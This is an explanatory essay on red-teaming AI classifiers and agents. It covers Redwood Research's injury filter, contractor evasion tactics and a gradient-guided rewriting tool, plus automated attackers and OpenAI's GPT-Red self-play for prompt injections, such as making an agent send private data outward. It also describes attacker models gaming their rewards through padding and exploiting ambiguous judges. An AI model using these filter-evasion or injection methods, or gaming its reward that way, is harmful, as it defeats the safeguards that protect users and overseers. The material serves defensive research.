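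Ziegler gave two reasons for allowing the extra freedom. First, another rule would have confused contractors and reduced the amount of data. Second, a future AI generator with harmful goals might deliberately write a sentence that fools the filter, so its usual behaviour would be a poor guide to what it might do. He described the attack as pretending to be the generator and trying to sneak something past the filter.

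The practical reason is stronger than it may seem, because it is hard to define what a generator "would write" when almost every sentence is improbable. If each of 20 tokens has a probability of one in ten, the sentence has a probability of $10^{-20}$, yet it might still be ordinary. A rule would have to be relative to other sentences of similar length, which a contractor could not judge without another tool.

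Filtering can also make rare completions much more common. Suppose the filter blocks 990 of every 1,000 completions for some prompt, and only one of the ten it accepts contains an injury it missed. The generator writes that kind of injury once in 1,000 draws, but such injuries appear in a tenth of the accepted completions. A rule that excluded completions because they were rare before filtering could therefore hide a serious problem.

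Ziegler's argument about future systems is a good reason to let attackers write completions when testing whether a filter could withstand a generator trying to defeat it. As far as anyone knew, the fan fiction model was not trying to defeat its filter, so the original plan of attacking through the prompt was better suited to estimating how often that system would fail.

### Below 5% but above 0.2%

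The cutoff for submitting training examples was a score of 5%, but the final filters blocked everything above about 0.2%.

Suppose a contractor wrote an injurious snippet that scored 2%. It was below the submission cutoff, so it entered the training data as an adversarial example. But a filter with the final threshold of 0.18% would have blocked any snippet with that score, which is about 11 times the threshold. The snippet met the rules of the attack without being a failure of the filter. If it had scored 0.1%, it would have been both. (In practice, the scores came from earlier versions of the classifier, so the same snippet could score higher or lower on the final one.)

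The looser cutoff conflicts with advice in Redwood Research's 2021 account. Shlegeris wrote that labelling completions the filter would reject was pointless, and that the best place to look for errors was just on the accepted side of the threshold. By that reasoning, contractors should have aimed for about 0.2%. But the 5% cutoff was stricter than the 10% used in the 2021 demonstration, and the team chose the final thresholds only after training the classifiers.

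A higher cutoff probably yields more examples for the same effort, because a contractor can stop sooner. Those examples may still help, since training on a snippet that scores 2% could also raise the scores of similar snippets that would otherwise get through the final filter. But contractors may stop at tricks that get scores below 5% and never find the ones that get them below 0.2%. The training data would then contain many near misses and too few of the failures that matter most.

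The usual training loss, the negative logarithm, doesn't correct for this. Raising an injurious snippet's score from 2% to 4% reduces the loss by 0.69, and so does raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, but only the second change alters the decision of a filter with a 0.18% threshold. Ziegler and colleagues recognised the general problem and tried loss functions designed to reflect the threshold better. The resulting classifiers behaved much like the others, although the team did not measure this rigorously.

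For the final test, contractors had to get the score below the filter's actual threshold. The interface rescaled the scores so that this threshold still appeared as 5%, and the task looked the same as before. Every rewrite they submitted had therefore passed the final filter, and those that labellers confirmed as injurious were real misses.

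## Collecting adversarial examples from contractors

Redwood Research paid people to attack the injury classifier because a program can lower a snippet's score but can't reliably tell whether it still describes an injury. Researchers at Facebook had used paid attackers on two other language tasks in 2019 and ran into some of the same problems.

### Earlier attacks by crowdworkers

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, started with a classifier for offensive messages, trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They asked paid crowdworkers to write messages that the workers found offensive but the classifier would accept. "Offensive" meant not OK to send in a friendly conversation with someone you had just met online. Each worker could earn up to five points, with two tries at each, and the points had no cash value. The team collected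 1,000 successful messages, retrained the classifier on them and repeated the process, for three rounds in total.

Workers scored 4.56 points on average in the first round, 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. From the second round on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the newest one. This requirement explains very little of the drop, because fewer than 1% of messages fooled the newest classifier but not the original.

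The workers also wrote differently when they had a classifier to beat. When the team only asked for offensive messages, 18.2% contained profanity, compared with 2.6% in the first adversarial round and 1.2% in the third. The word "not" became more common, and workers turned to figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

Training on adversarial messages made the classifier better at resisting this kind of attack than training on ordinary ones. On test messages from all three rounds, a classifier trained on adversarial messages had an F1 score of 67.6, and one trained on the same number of ordinary offensive messages had 41.8. (F1 combines the share of offensive messages caught with the share of flagged messages that are offensive.) But when the team let workers reply to a conversation instead of writing a standalone message, the workers' average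 score rose again to 2.89. One worker answered a person who loved to read with "reading the menu doesnt count", which is offensive only as a reply.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) used a similar method on a larger scale in *Adversarial NLI*. Their models classified a statement about a passage as definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Writers received a passage and a target answer, and had to write a statement that matched the target answer but that the model would misclassify. In one passage, a rugby crowd chants the name of a goose that has run onto the field. One writer's statement was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, which is definitely correct, but the model labelled it "neither".

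Writers had five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds, and they saw the probability the model gave to each answer. Two other people checked every apparent model error, and a third settled disagreements. Writers received a bonus for confirmed errors, and the pay rose as the rounds got harder.

| Round | Examples collected | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Average time per confirmed error |
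|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18,946 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.3 minutes |
| 2 | 47,460 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 5.9 minutes |
| 3 | 102,859 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 4.7 minutes |

The third round looks slightly easier than the second because it added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and other sources. On Wikipedia passages alone, the confirmed error rate fell to 6.9%.

The checkers failed to confirm about 38% of the apparent model errors in the first round and about half in the next two. So as the models improved, an apparent error was more likely to be a doubtful case or the writer's own mistake, even though writers had a financial reason to avoid both.

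Nie and colleagues also used some writers' work only for testing. Before training on the new data, RoBERTa, the type of model that writers attacked in the later rounds, got 31.1% of the whole test set right and 31.4% of the part by these test-only writers. After training, it got 53.7% and 49.7% right. The test-only writers' statements were no harder for the model before training, so about four points of the improvement on the whole test set probably came from learning the other writers' habits. A developer who tests a classifier only on attacks by the people who wrote its training data will overestimate how much it has improved.

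### The injury project's two rounds

In most earlier projects of this kind, people could easily find errors without help. Ziegler and colleagues found that their classifier became harder to fool after initial adversarial training, so they gave the contractors better tools.

In the first round, contractors worked by hand, typing a prompt and a completion into a web page and revising the text until it met the 5% cutoff. The journalist Kelsey Piper organised a party to collect more examples. This round produced 1,492 training examples and 253 validation examples for comparing versions of the classifier. Partway through the round, the team replaced the target with a classifier trained on some of the examples collected so far, hoping to get more varied attacks.

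After using a language model to paraphrase these examples, the team began a second round with contractors, who now rewrote existing snippets using software that suggested changes. The contractors produced 4,904 rewrites for training and 1,513 for validation, and the team again updated the target once during the round.

### How the rewriting tool works

The tool helps a person decide which word to change and what to change it to. For the first decision, it highlights tokens in yellow according to the size of the gradient:

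$$h_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\right\rVert$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output and $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the classifier. Replacing a word is a much bigger change than a gradient measures, so the highlighting is only a rough guide to where to look.

When the contractor clicks on a token, a separate language model proposes plausible replacements. The tool sorts these by how much each would lower the classifier's score. Clicking between two tokens produces a similar list of words to insert. The contractor can also type freely.

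Suppose a snippet about a stabbing scores 40%, and the person clicks on "knife". The tool might offer "ribbon", which would lower the score to 12%, and "blade", which would lower it to 38%. "Ribbon" is at the top of the list but probably removes the injury, while "blade" keeps the injury but barely lowers the score. The person has to find a word on the list that lowers the score enough and still keeps the injury, then move on to another token.

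Accepting every top suggestion soon produces nonsense. The blogger Scott Alexander tried this in Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, starting with a sentence about a friendly wizard who makes a nuclear bomb fizzle out. The score fell from 47.69% to 2.62%, but the sentence was now about a glyph casting a hologram that warped a laser sword. He did better when he also used his own judgement. He described an exploding bomb as a flower of light, which scored 37.91%, and eventually got a version down to 0.75%. The tool also suggested naming the plane "the Chrysalis", and Alexander had no idea why that helped.

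### A rewrite from 0.67 to 0.002

Ziegler and colleagues include a record of one rewrite made against the classifier trained on the handwritten examples. In the original snippet, a character scans rubble through binoculars, thinks he may have seen a survivor, and says he had expected to search over a hundred bodies in that building alone.

| Time | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3:27 | Original snippet | 0.67 |
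| 3:35 | Suggested words near the start, then small repairs by hand | 0.27 |
| 3:42 | Many suggested words in the prompt and completion | 0.066 |
| 3:42 | A new clause, written by hand | 0.11 |
| 3:46 | Many suggested words at the end of the completion | 0.0059 |
| 3:46 | The ending revised by hand | 0.072 |
| 3:48 | More suggested words at the end | 0.0034 |
| 3:49 | A small repair by hand | 0.0026 |
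| 3:50 | A longer completion, using both methods | 0.002 |

The process took 23 minutes. The large drops in the score came from the tool's suggestions, and two of the handwritten changes raised it again. But the handwritten clauses also gave the tool new words to replace. Later substitutions had the most effect in one of these clauses, which was about finding a survivor.

The injury became less clear with successive edits. An early edit changed "over a hundred bodies" to "like a hundred lifeless bodies", where "like" means "roughly". By 3:49 the narrator was expecting to go "tearing around like a hundred mummified rotting bodies". This can be read as a comparison, so the completion may not mention any dead people. Each change was small, and the person making them knew what the sentence had originally meant, so the loss of clarity would have been easy to miss. A labeller who saw only the final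 text might well have answered "No".

### How much time the tool saved

In a small experiment with the baseline classifier, contractors took 20 minutes on average to find an adversarial example without the tool (95% confidence interval 16 to 24) and 13 minutes with it (12 to 14). They also said the work was much more frustrating without the tool.

The tool makes contractors about 1.5 times as fast. In 1,000 hours, they would find about 4,600 examples with it and 3,000 without it. Before the experiment, Ziegler had guessed in a forum comment that the tool sped up the attack by roughly ten times. In a later comment as dmz, he put the measured gain at two times for the weak examples contractors were finding, which is high for the baseline classifier. He added that the tool seemed to help the researchers much more when they looked for severe failures, but the team did not measure this. The team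 also did not test the highlighting and the suggestions separately, so it is unclear which of them saved the time.

The tool may also have narrowed the search. Ziegler said in his AXRP interview that contractors probably weren't exploring the full range of possible text and relied on a handful of strategies. Starting from existing snippets also gave them less reason to think of injuries the classifier had never seen.

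### Why contractors wrote doubtful injuries

Most of the contractors' examples were borderline. In one that Redwood Research calls typical, a woman has just slit someone's throat, and a companion comments on how hard she made it look. In the completion, she replies that he made it look so easy yesterday. A reader can only infer that he slit a throat the day before.

Redwood Research blamed its own instructions. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the completion injurious, and they did. If $f(x)$ is the score of a snippet and $s(x)$ is how severe and unmistakable its injury is, the contractors' task was

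$$\min_x f(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(x)\ge s_0$$

where $s_0$ is the faintest injury that a labeller would still accept. Redwood Research really wanted the reverse, the worst injury that could get past a filter with threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\max_x s(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x)<\varepsilon$$

A classifier that works at all usually gives clearer injuries higher scores, so making the injury fainter is one of the easiest ways to lower the score. A contractor solving the first problem will therefore tend to stop near $s_0$. The second problem does not reward making the injury fainter.

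The on-screen instructions did ask for more than a bare minimum, telling contractors that "your label for it should still clearly be a Yes". But contractors got constant feedback on the score, which updated as they worked, and very little on the injury, which someone else checked later.

It is hard to say how much the contractors' pay contributed, because the team hired many of them through another company and did not have figures for their hourly pay.

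### The tactics that worked

Surge AI reports that the best attackers among its contractors had a background in creative writing, some understanding of machine learning and a lot of patience. Their first ideas, including euphemisms, simple abstractions and double negatives, failed. Surge AI describes two tactics that worked.

One tactic, which Surge AI calls logical misdirection, is to say that something must happen to prevent an injury, then say that it didn't happen. In Surge AI's example, Jackie has to press a button before a timer runs out or a crate will crush her legs, and the timer runs out. The other tactic is poetic description, such as writing that "wine-colored wetness" leaves a man's body instead of mentioning blood.

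Both tactics tend to produce the kind of example that Redwood Research later regretted. Logical misdirection leaves the injury unstated, and poetic description makes it harder for both people and the classifier to recognise. Once contractors found a tactic that worked, they could "double down" on it, as Surge AI puts it, and write many variations. This is a sensible way to produce examples quickly, but the classifier probably learns little from the hundredth failed attempt to stop a timer that it couldn't learn from the first few dozen.

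Crowdworkers have done the same thing on other projects. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that some of them reused a template that asked for an insulting term for some group, beginning with some letter. By changing the group and the letter, a worker could produce many attacks without much thought about whether they were useful. Workers earned more by completing more tasks in the same time, so reusing the template could increase their pay.

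### Paying for severity or novelty

Redwood Research suggested rewarding contractors for the most egregious failures they could find. A plain stabbing that scored 0.15% and a hint of one that scored 0.05% both get past a threshold of 0.18%, but the plain stabbing would earn more. This corrects the mistake in the instructions. However, it requires people to grade severity, on which they may disagree, and it would produce fewer examples per hour. A Redwood researcher needed about 40 minutes to find one severe failure, even with the tool. At that rate, 1,000 hours would yield 1,500 examples instead of 4,600. Redwood Research thought the severe examples would be more useful for training, which seems likely if the aim is to eliminate severe failures, but it had not tried the scheme on this task.

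A cheaper option is to pay a bonus only when independent checkers agree that the injury is explicit. This would keep doubtful examples from counting as successes, but it might help less than hoped. Nie and colleagues offered their writers a similar bonus, and checkers still failed to confirm half of the apparent errors in the later rounds.

Paying contractors for novelty is meant to stop them from repeating themselves, but someone has to decide what counts as new. A program could compare texts automatically, but attackers can satisfy such a measure without finding a new weakness. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an AI attacker that was rewarded for varied attacks and could easily increase its reward by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers added a penalty for length. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025)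 warns that attacks can also share a style or a type of harm even when software that compares their meanings rates them as different. Contractors paid by such a measure could learn to exploit it in similar ways. A reviewer who sorts attacks by tactic would be harder to fool, and would notice that ten stories about different timers all use logical misdirection.

Competitions offer another way to reward originality. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one in which people tried to make AI systems follow instructions planted in material the systems were processing. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, but a rival could take the prize by submitting a shorter one. The top scorers also won between $250 and $8,000. The organisers wanted to encourage innovation. Rewarding the shortest attack discourages padding, but competitors can win by trimming a known attack,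 so the rule rewards refinement at least as much as new ideas.

OpenAI used a shared prize to keep people working on difficult targets. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to follow its operator's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them. They then hired 127 people across the United States, with education ranging from a high school diploma to a PhD, to attack it. On top of base pay, they offered a prize for each target and task of $30 per person assigned, split among those who succeeded. With the usual 17 people, the prize was $510, so a lone winner would get $510, but each person would get only $30 if everyone succeeded.

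This gives attackers a reason to persist when others are failing and not to share their methods. It does little to make successful attackers different, because two people who independently find the same trick both get paid. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, while the average number of attempts per task rose from 33 to 52. Guo and colleagues take the rise as a sign of greater effort, though it could also occur if people stop once they succeed. Nobody attacked the same models under a different payment scheme, so we can't tell how much the prize helped.

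A program checked for things like a forbidden word or a leaked password to judge whether these attacks had succeeded, so attackers had nothing to gain from ambiguity. The injury project could not have used this method because it needed people to check every attack.

### Changing the instructions, the attackers or the target

Rewriting the instructions given to contractors costs almost nothing. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published red-teaming exercises, in which people or programs tried to make AI systems misbehave. The instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words, and some didn't define what counted as harmful. The researchers then took five sets of instructions written for people, wrote 45 versions of them and gave these to an AI attacker. They kept the attacker and its method the same and ran 22,500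 attacks on five language models.

Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they didn't. They succeeded less often when the instructions included a definition of harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the odds of success almost as much as changing the model under attack.

The results for examples and definitions are weak evidence about contractors. The attacker was a program, and safety training may have made it refuse when given an explicit definition of harm, which wouldn't happen with a person. There were also only five original sets of instructions, so the ones with examples may have differed in other ways that affected the results. A higher success rate also doesn't mean more varied attacks. If examples help because attackers imitate them, adding examples may produce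 more successful attacks but fewer kinds of them.

Still, the study makes it reasonable to ask whether attackers in the injury project should have the full definition of injury, which came with eight pages on edge cases, according to Astral Codex Ten. Labellers needed that guidance to give consistent answers, but it also shows attackers how slight an injury can be and still count. Attackers might do better with a short instruction to describe an obvious injury, leaving the edge cases to the labellers.

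Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving attackers better training. Researchers on the team found more severe failures than the contractors did, partly because they used different rules of thumb, which a developer could teach to contractors. But contractors who are all taught the same things may end up using the same tactics. Recruiting people with different backgrounds avoids this. It also makes it harder for the classifier to learn a few writers' habits, as seems to have happened to some extent in Adversarial NLI. Training works best when contractors can't find severe failures, and recruitment works best when they keep finding the same ones.

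Developers can also vary the model that writers attack. In their later rounds, Nie and colleagues trained several versions of the model and picked one at random for each try, so that writers couldn't exploit a quirk of a single version. The statements they collected fooled the whole group, which did much worse than chance on the test examples from those rounds. However, writers still gain just as much from a tactic that works on every version.

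The developer has to retrain the target on an old tactic to make it stop working. Redwood Research thought it should have done this far more often than once per round. In the experiments with AI attackers described in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), attacks took longer to become alike when the defender was updated, but by the 24th iteration they were about as narrow as they were without updates. Those attackers learned by repeating whatever was rewarded, which tends to reduce variety by itself. Updates may work better with people, who get bored and can be told to try something else. But a contractor who earns the same for a variation as for a new idea has a similar reason to settle on whatever still works.

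## Generating adversarial examples automatically

A program can write thousands of candidate attacks in 13 minutes, the time a contractor with the rewriting tool needed to find one adversarial example. Each candidate still needs a correct label, and the classifier under attack can't provide it because the useful candidates are the ones it gets wrong. Much of the work on automatic attacks has gone into getting labels from another source.

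### Paraphrases of the contractors' examples

Ziegler and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase the adversarial examples that people had written by hand. They gave it several sample paraphrases and instructed it to change names and details, keep the main events and preserve any hint of injury in the last sentence. They discarded paraphrases that their classifier already rejected and kept sampling until they had 5 to 10 accepted paraphrases of each snippet. People then labelled the accepted paraphrases.

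Paraphrasing the 1,492 handwritten training examples produced another 12,514, about eight for each original. But labellers marked only 21% of the paraphrases as injurious, compared with 46% of the originals. The team therefore gained about 2,600 injurious examples, less than four times the 690 or so it already had.

The selection method probably explains part of the drop. Suppose GPT-3 writes 100 paraphrases of an injurious snippet and accidentally removes the injury from 20 of them. If the classifier accepts 75% of the harmless versions and 5% of the injurious ones, the team keeps 15 harmless paraphrases and 4 injurious ones. Only 21% of the accepted paraphrases are injurious, even though GPT-3 preserved the injury in 80% of the paraphrases it wrote.

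The paraphrases also stay close to tactics that people had already found. In one of the samples given to GPT-3, a narrator fires at two people and reports only that he was successful. The paraphrase moves the scene to a front yard and says that he achieved his goal, so the reader still has to infer that the bullets hit someone. Training on many such versions could stop a classifier from merely memorising one sentence about a shooting. But it is unlikely to prepare the classifier for a tactic that no contractor had thought of, because GPT-3's instructions were to keep the events the same.

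The paraphrases seem to have helped, since contractors took longer to fool the classifier trained with them than the one trained only on ordinary and handwritten examples. However, the team did not test the obvious alternative of paying people to write more original examples, so we can't say how many paraphrases it takes to match one original example.

### Rewarding disagreement between classifiers

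The injury project also tried to train a language model to write adversarial examples. Training it required a reward for each attempt, but no program could reliably tell whether a snippet was injurious. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the language model for snippets they strongly disagreed about. At least one classifier had to be wrong about any such snippet, so the language model could look for errors without anyone labeling its snippets.

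Disagreement between the two classifiers doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose one gives a snippet a score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.02. The second has missed an injury if the snippet is injurious, and the first has raised a false alarm if it is harmless. The attacker earns the same reward in both cases.

The attacker often found false alarms. The team had trained its classifiers to be cautious, so a search for any kind of error would mostly turn up harmless text.

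The attacker also produced little variety because of mode collapse, in which a model repeats whatever has earned a reward. The team tried two training methods, then moved on without measuring the results carefully. The attacker's failure is a good reason to distrust disagreement as a reward, but only weak evidence against trained attackers in general.

### Using a classifier as the judge

Labels are easier to get when the target is a chatbot, because a classifier can label the chatbot's answers. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used one language model to write questions, a chatbot to answer them and a classifier to decide whether each answer was offensive. The questions read like something a user might type, whereas earlier programs that used gradients to search for harmful tokens had often produced gibberish.

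The language model first wrote 500,000 questions without any training in how to attack. The judge marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive, for a total of 18,444 apparent failures. The researchers then trained the question-writing model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high reward. The share of offensive replies rose above 40%, but 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible". Asking people what they would do if they were invisible worked well, so the training had led the model to ask mostly that.

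A stronger penalty for drifting from the original language model reduced this problem. With it, the trained models wrote questions about as effective and varied as those written by paid human attackers. People and models still seemed to find partly different failures. The human attackers' questions were themselves offensive 36% of the time, compared with at most 19% for questions from the models trained by reinforcement learning.

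All these success rates depend on the judge. A person can check the replies it flags and discard the harmless ones, but nobody looks again at an offensive reply that it passes. The attacker also gets no reward for finding that reply, so reinforcement learning can steer the attacker away from the failures the judge misses. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the judge's threshold and having people check the extra false alarms.

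### Training an attacker against a guard classifier

A guard classifier screens text going into or coming out of an AI system. To target a guard, a developer can start with labeled text and ask the attacker to preserve the label. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* to train a small classifier in English, French, German and Spanish.

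Their generator takes a labelled text and writes eight new ones that are supposed to deserve the same label. Those that the classifier gets wrong go into its training data. The generator then trains to prefer texts that fool the classifier, the researchers retrain the classifier from scratch, and the process repeats. In simplified notation, the two models play this game:

$$\min_\theta\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p_\phi(\cdot\mid x,y)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x')\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\phi\,\Vert\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

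Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the classifier and the generator, and $p_\theta(y\mid x')$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. The formula resembles the one from Mądry and colleagues, except that a generator of hard examples replaces the search for the single hardest one. The last term measures how far the generator has moved from its original version, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving.

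Deng and colleagues prove that the game can settle into an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. This guarantee is limited because the proof requires a large enough $\beta$, which keeps the generator close to its original version. A classifier could reach the equilibrium and still fail on text that this generator would almost never write. The experiments also used a $\beta$ of 0.01, far too small to meet the proof's condition.

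The proof assumes that the original text's label is still correct for the new text. To check this, the researchers had an untrained copy of the generator rate each new text's harmfulness from 1 to 5. They kept a text based on a harmless original only if it scored 2 or less, and one based on a harmful original only if it scored 3 or more. Knowing the intended label also let them distinguish misses from false alarms, which was not possible with the injury project's disagreement reward.

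The rating model had 8 billion parameters, 16 times as many as the smallest classifier. But the generator started as the same model, so the two may well make errors on the same texts.

The classifier's average F1 score in English was 74.9 across six standard safety tests, compared with 63.4 for Llama Guard 3, a much larger guard model from Meta. It did worse than Llama Guard 3 on two of the tests, and its original training data included the training sets of two others. Over successive rounds, the classifier improved most in languages other than English. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the text added in the first round, so the extra French, German and Spanish may have contributed more to this improvement than the adversarial search did. The tests were also fixed collections of text, so they don't measure how long the classifier would withstand an attacker who adapts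 to it.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, tested a guard against adaptive attackers. The guard protects web agents, AI systems that browse and click on a user's behalf, from prompt injections. These are instructions an attacker plants in a webpage or other material in the hope that the AI will follow them. The researchers gave a language model a malicious goal and a place on a page to write an injection. The model kept a record of what had worked on that page and site, and had access to the guard's reasoning. A validator discarded attempts that did not pursue the goal, did not fit the page or were not real injections. The guard then trained on the valid attempts that had fooled it.

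The label is easier to establish here than in the injury task, because every attack begins with a known malicious purpose. The validator only has to confirm that the text still serves that purpose.

In training, the attacker had up to five tries at each case. Attacks on the final guard almost never succeeded within five tries, but with ten tries they succeeded in 3% to 6% of cases. The researchers also ran a separately developed attack program on 1,700 cases, and about 3% of its attacks succeeded, compared with about 92% against two older defences. In one test of ordinary browsing, the guard raised false alarms on only about 0.25% of steps, so it wasn't stopping attacks by blocking everything.

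### How GPT-Red trains by self-play

OpenAI has applied the same idea on a far larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to find prompt injections. OpenAI then used this model to train GPT-5.6 to resist them. *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026 but kept it in-house.

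The defender in this work is a language model that uses the text it reads to carry out a task, rather than scoring it as a classifier would. The attack succeeds if the defender takes the attacker's intended action.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find and summarise some reviews. The training system chooses a defender and one place where the attacker, GPT-Red, may write, such as a single search result. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, for example to make the agent send simulated private data to an outside address. GPT-Red can see the user's latest message and the original search result. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the result. It submits one final version when it judges the attack ready or runs out of time.

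The system checks that this version follows the rules, inserts it into the search result and lets the defender continue. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender carries out the attacker's goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task. Reinforcement learning then updates both models before the next round, in a process called self-play.

The defender has to complete the task because otherwise it could resist every attack by refusing to do anything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) deals with the same problem by mixing harmless requests into the defender's training and rewarding useful answers to them. For a classifier, the equivalent is a limit on the false positive rate.

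Wallace and colleagues found that a language model's attacks succeeded more often when it could revise them after seeing each result than when it used the same number of queries on independent attempts. The advantage grew with the number of queries. The injury project's contractors had worked in a similar way, watching the score change as they edited.

### Keeping the attacks valid and varied

A trained attacker will exploit any mistake in the rules, so Wallace and colleagues used both programs and language models to check the attacks that their attacker model, GPT-Red, submitted. GPT-Red received no reward for an attack that changed a part of the system it wasn't allowed to change. If a task gave it control of a webpage, for example, it could change the page's text but not the way the agent's search tool worked. Some tasks also limited the length of the attack or required a particular format.

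The researchers added further checks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get forbidden help from a model. They rejected any attack that already contained the harmful information and only asked the defender to translate or rearrange it, because the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. They also rejected attacks that did not resemble a plausible conversation.

Some attackers still won by exploiting ambiguous rules. In one task, the defender had instructions not to use emojis or other symbols. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the program judging the result counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe this as a common trick. The injury project's contractors had similarly submitted snippets that barely qualified as injurious. An automatic judge gives quick and consistent answers, but an attacker can learn its mistakes along with the defender's.

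The other difficulty was that in early experiments with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The final system used many defenders with different strengths. An attack that fooled one might earn no reward against another, so GPT-Red had to probe each defender for its particular weaknesses.

To see whether this worked, the researchers trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to its targets. This is encouraging because in the experiments in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, updating the defender only delayed the loss of variety. But an attack can fail to transfer because of a small difference in wording, so we can't infer from this result how many distinct tactics GPT-Red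 had found. It did find some failures that OpenAI considered new. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes attacks that spread between agents in simulations.

GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, and its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call it the largest published safety training run of its kind. Few other developers could afford to repeat it. The researchers did not report how well a full system would have done with, say, a tenth of the computation.

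### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red

Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition and people succeeded in 13%, according to OpenAI's figures in InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026). GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write an attack without trying it first, and much better when it could practise on the defender. Practising on the defender therefore explains some of GPT-Red's lead over people, but GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 when both could practise.

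On ten other tasks that involved stealing data, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks on the harder ones. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. In the competition scenarios, people had already decided where an attack could go and what it should achieve.

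The researchers trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red alongside its ordinary tasks. To test whether this training also helped against unseen attacks, they ranked a set of attacks by how often each succeeded against a defender, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out from training one dataset from each broad type of task and all of agentic coding, in which an AI works on software with access to files and other tools.

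By the end of training, GPT-5.6 resisted more than 50% of the attacks in each of these held-out tests, and 89% in the best case, even though it had trained only on weaker attacks or different tasks. Some of the failures may be labelling errors, which the researchers say prevented any model from reaching 100% on certain tests. The attacks were designed to be unusually strong, so their success rate is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 would fail in ordinary use.

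In another exercise, GPT-Red attacked successive OpenAI models in the competition scenarios, and its average success rate fell below 4% for GPT-5.6. The remaining risk depends on how the successful attacks are spread across scenarios. An average of 4% could mean that attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others, or that they succeed on 4% of attempts in every scenario. In the second case, an attacker with 20 independent tries would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's deployed products should be harder to attack because they have additional safeguards that this exercise left out.

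The attacker in this exercise also generated the attacks used to train GPT-5.6. Nie and colleagues had found that a model trained on some people's examples improved less against other people's, so GPT-5.6 could similarly have improved less against other attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted all the human attacks from the original competition, after the researchers corrected one grading error. But people had written those attacks for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6.

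Results on direct injections, where the attack comes from the user, varied widely with the type of attack. GPT-5.1 resisted only 5.2% of attacks that imitated the defender's reasoning, whereas GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. GPT-5.6's 4.1% failure rate on these attacks is still about 80 times the 0.05% rate for difficult direct injections that InternetUA attributes to OpenAI, so a single headline figure can be quite misleading.

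The two models also differ in many ways besides GPT-Red's attacks. A smaller experiment, in which Wallace and colleagues varied only the attacker, gives better evidence for the training method. Defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning improved fastest and ended up the most robust. Those trained against a fixed language model did worse, even when that model could revise its attacks.

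### What carries over to classifiers

A program can often check whether an attack on an agent has worked, for example by detecting that the agent sent private data to the wrong address. The injury project needed people to judge its attacks, and would still have needed them if it had used self-play. Today, though, a much more capable model than GPT-3 could probably label most of the project's snippets.

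Attacks on jailbreak classifiers are easier to label because the attacker has a specific harmful request, which a judge can compare with the answer that gets past the classifier. Developers can also have language models write training examples from written rules, which supply the intended labels. In both cases, people need to check a sample of the labels, particularly for attacks that succeed unusually often, since these may be exploiting the judge.

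Other parts of the method should transfer more directly. A developer could let the attacker query the classifier repeatedly, train the attacker against several classifiers at once, and reserve the strongest attacks for testing. Querying should take much less compute than it did for GPT-Red, because a classifier only has to score a text, while an agent may need many steps to finish a task.

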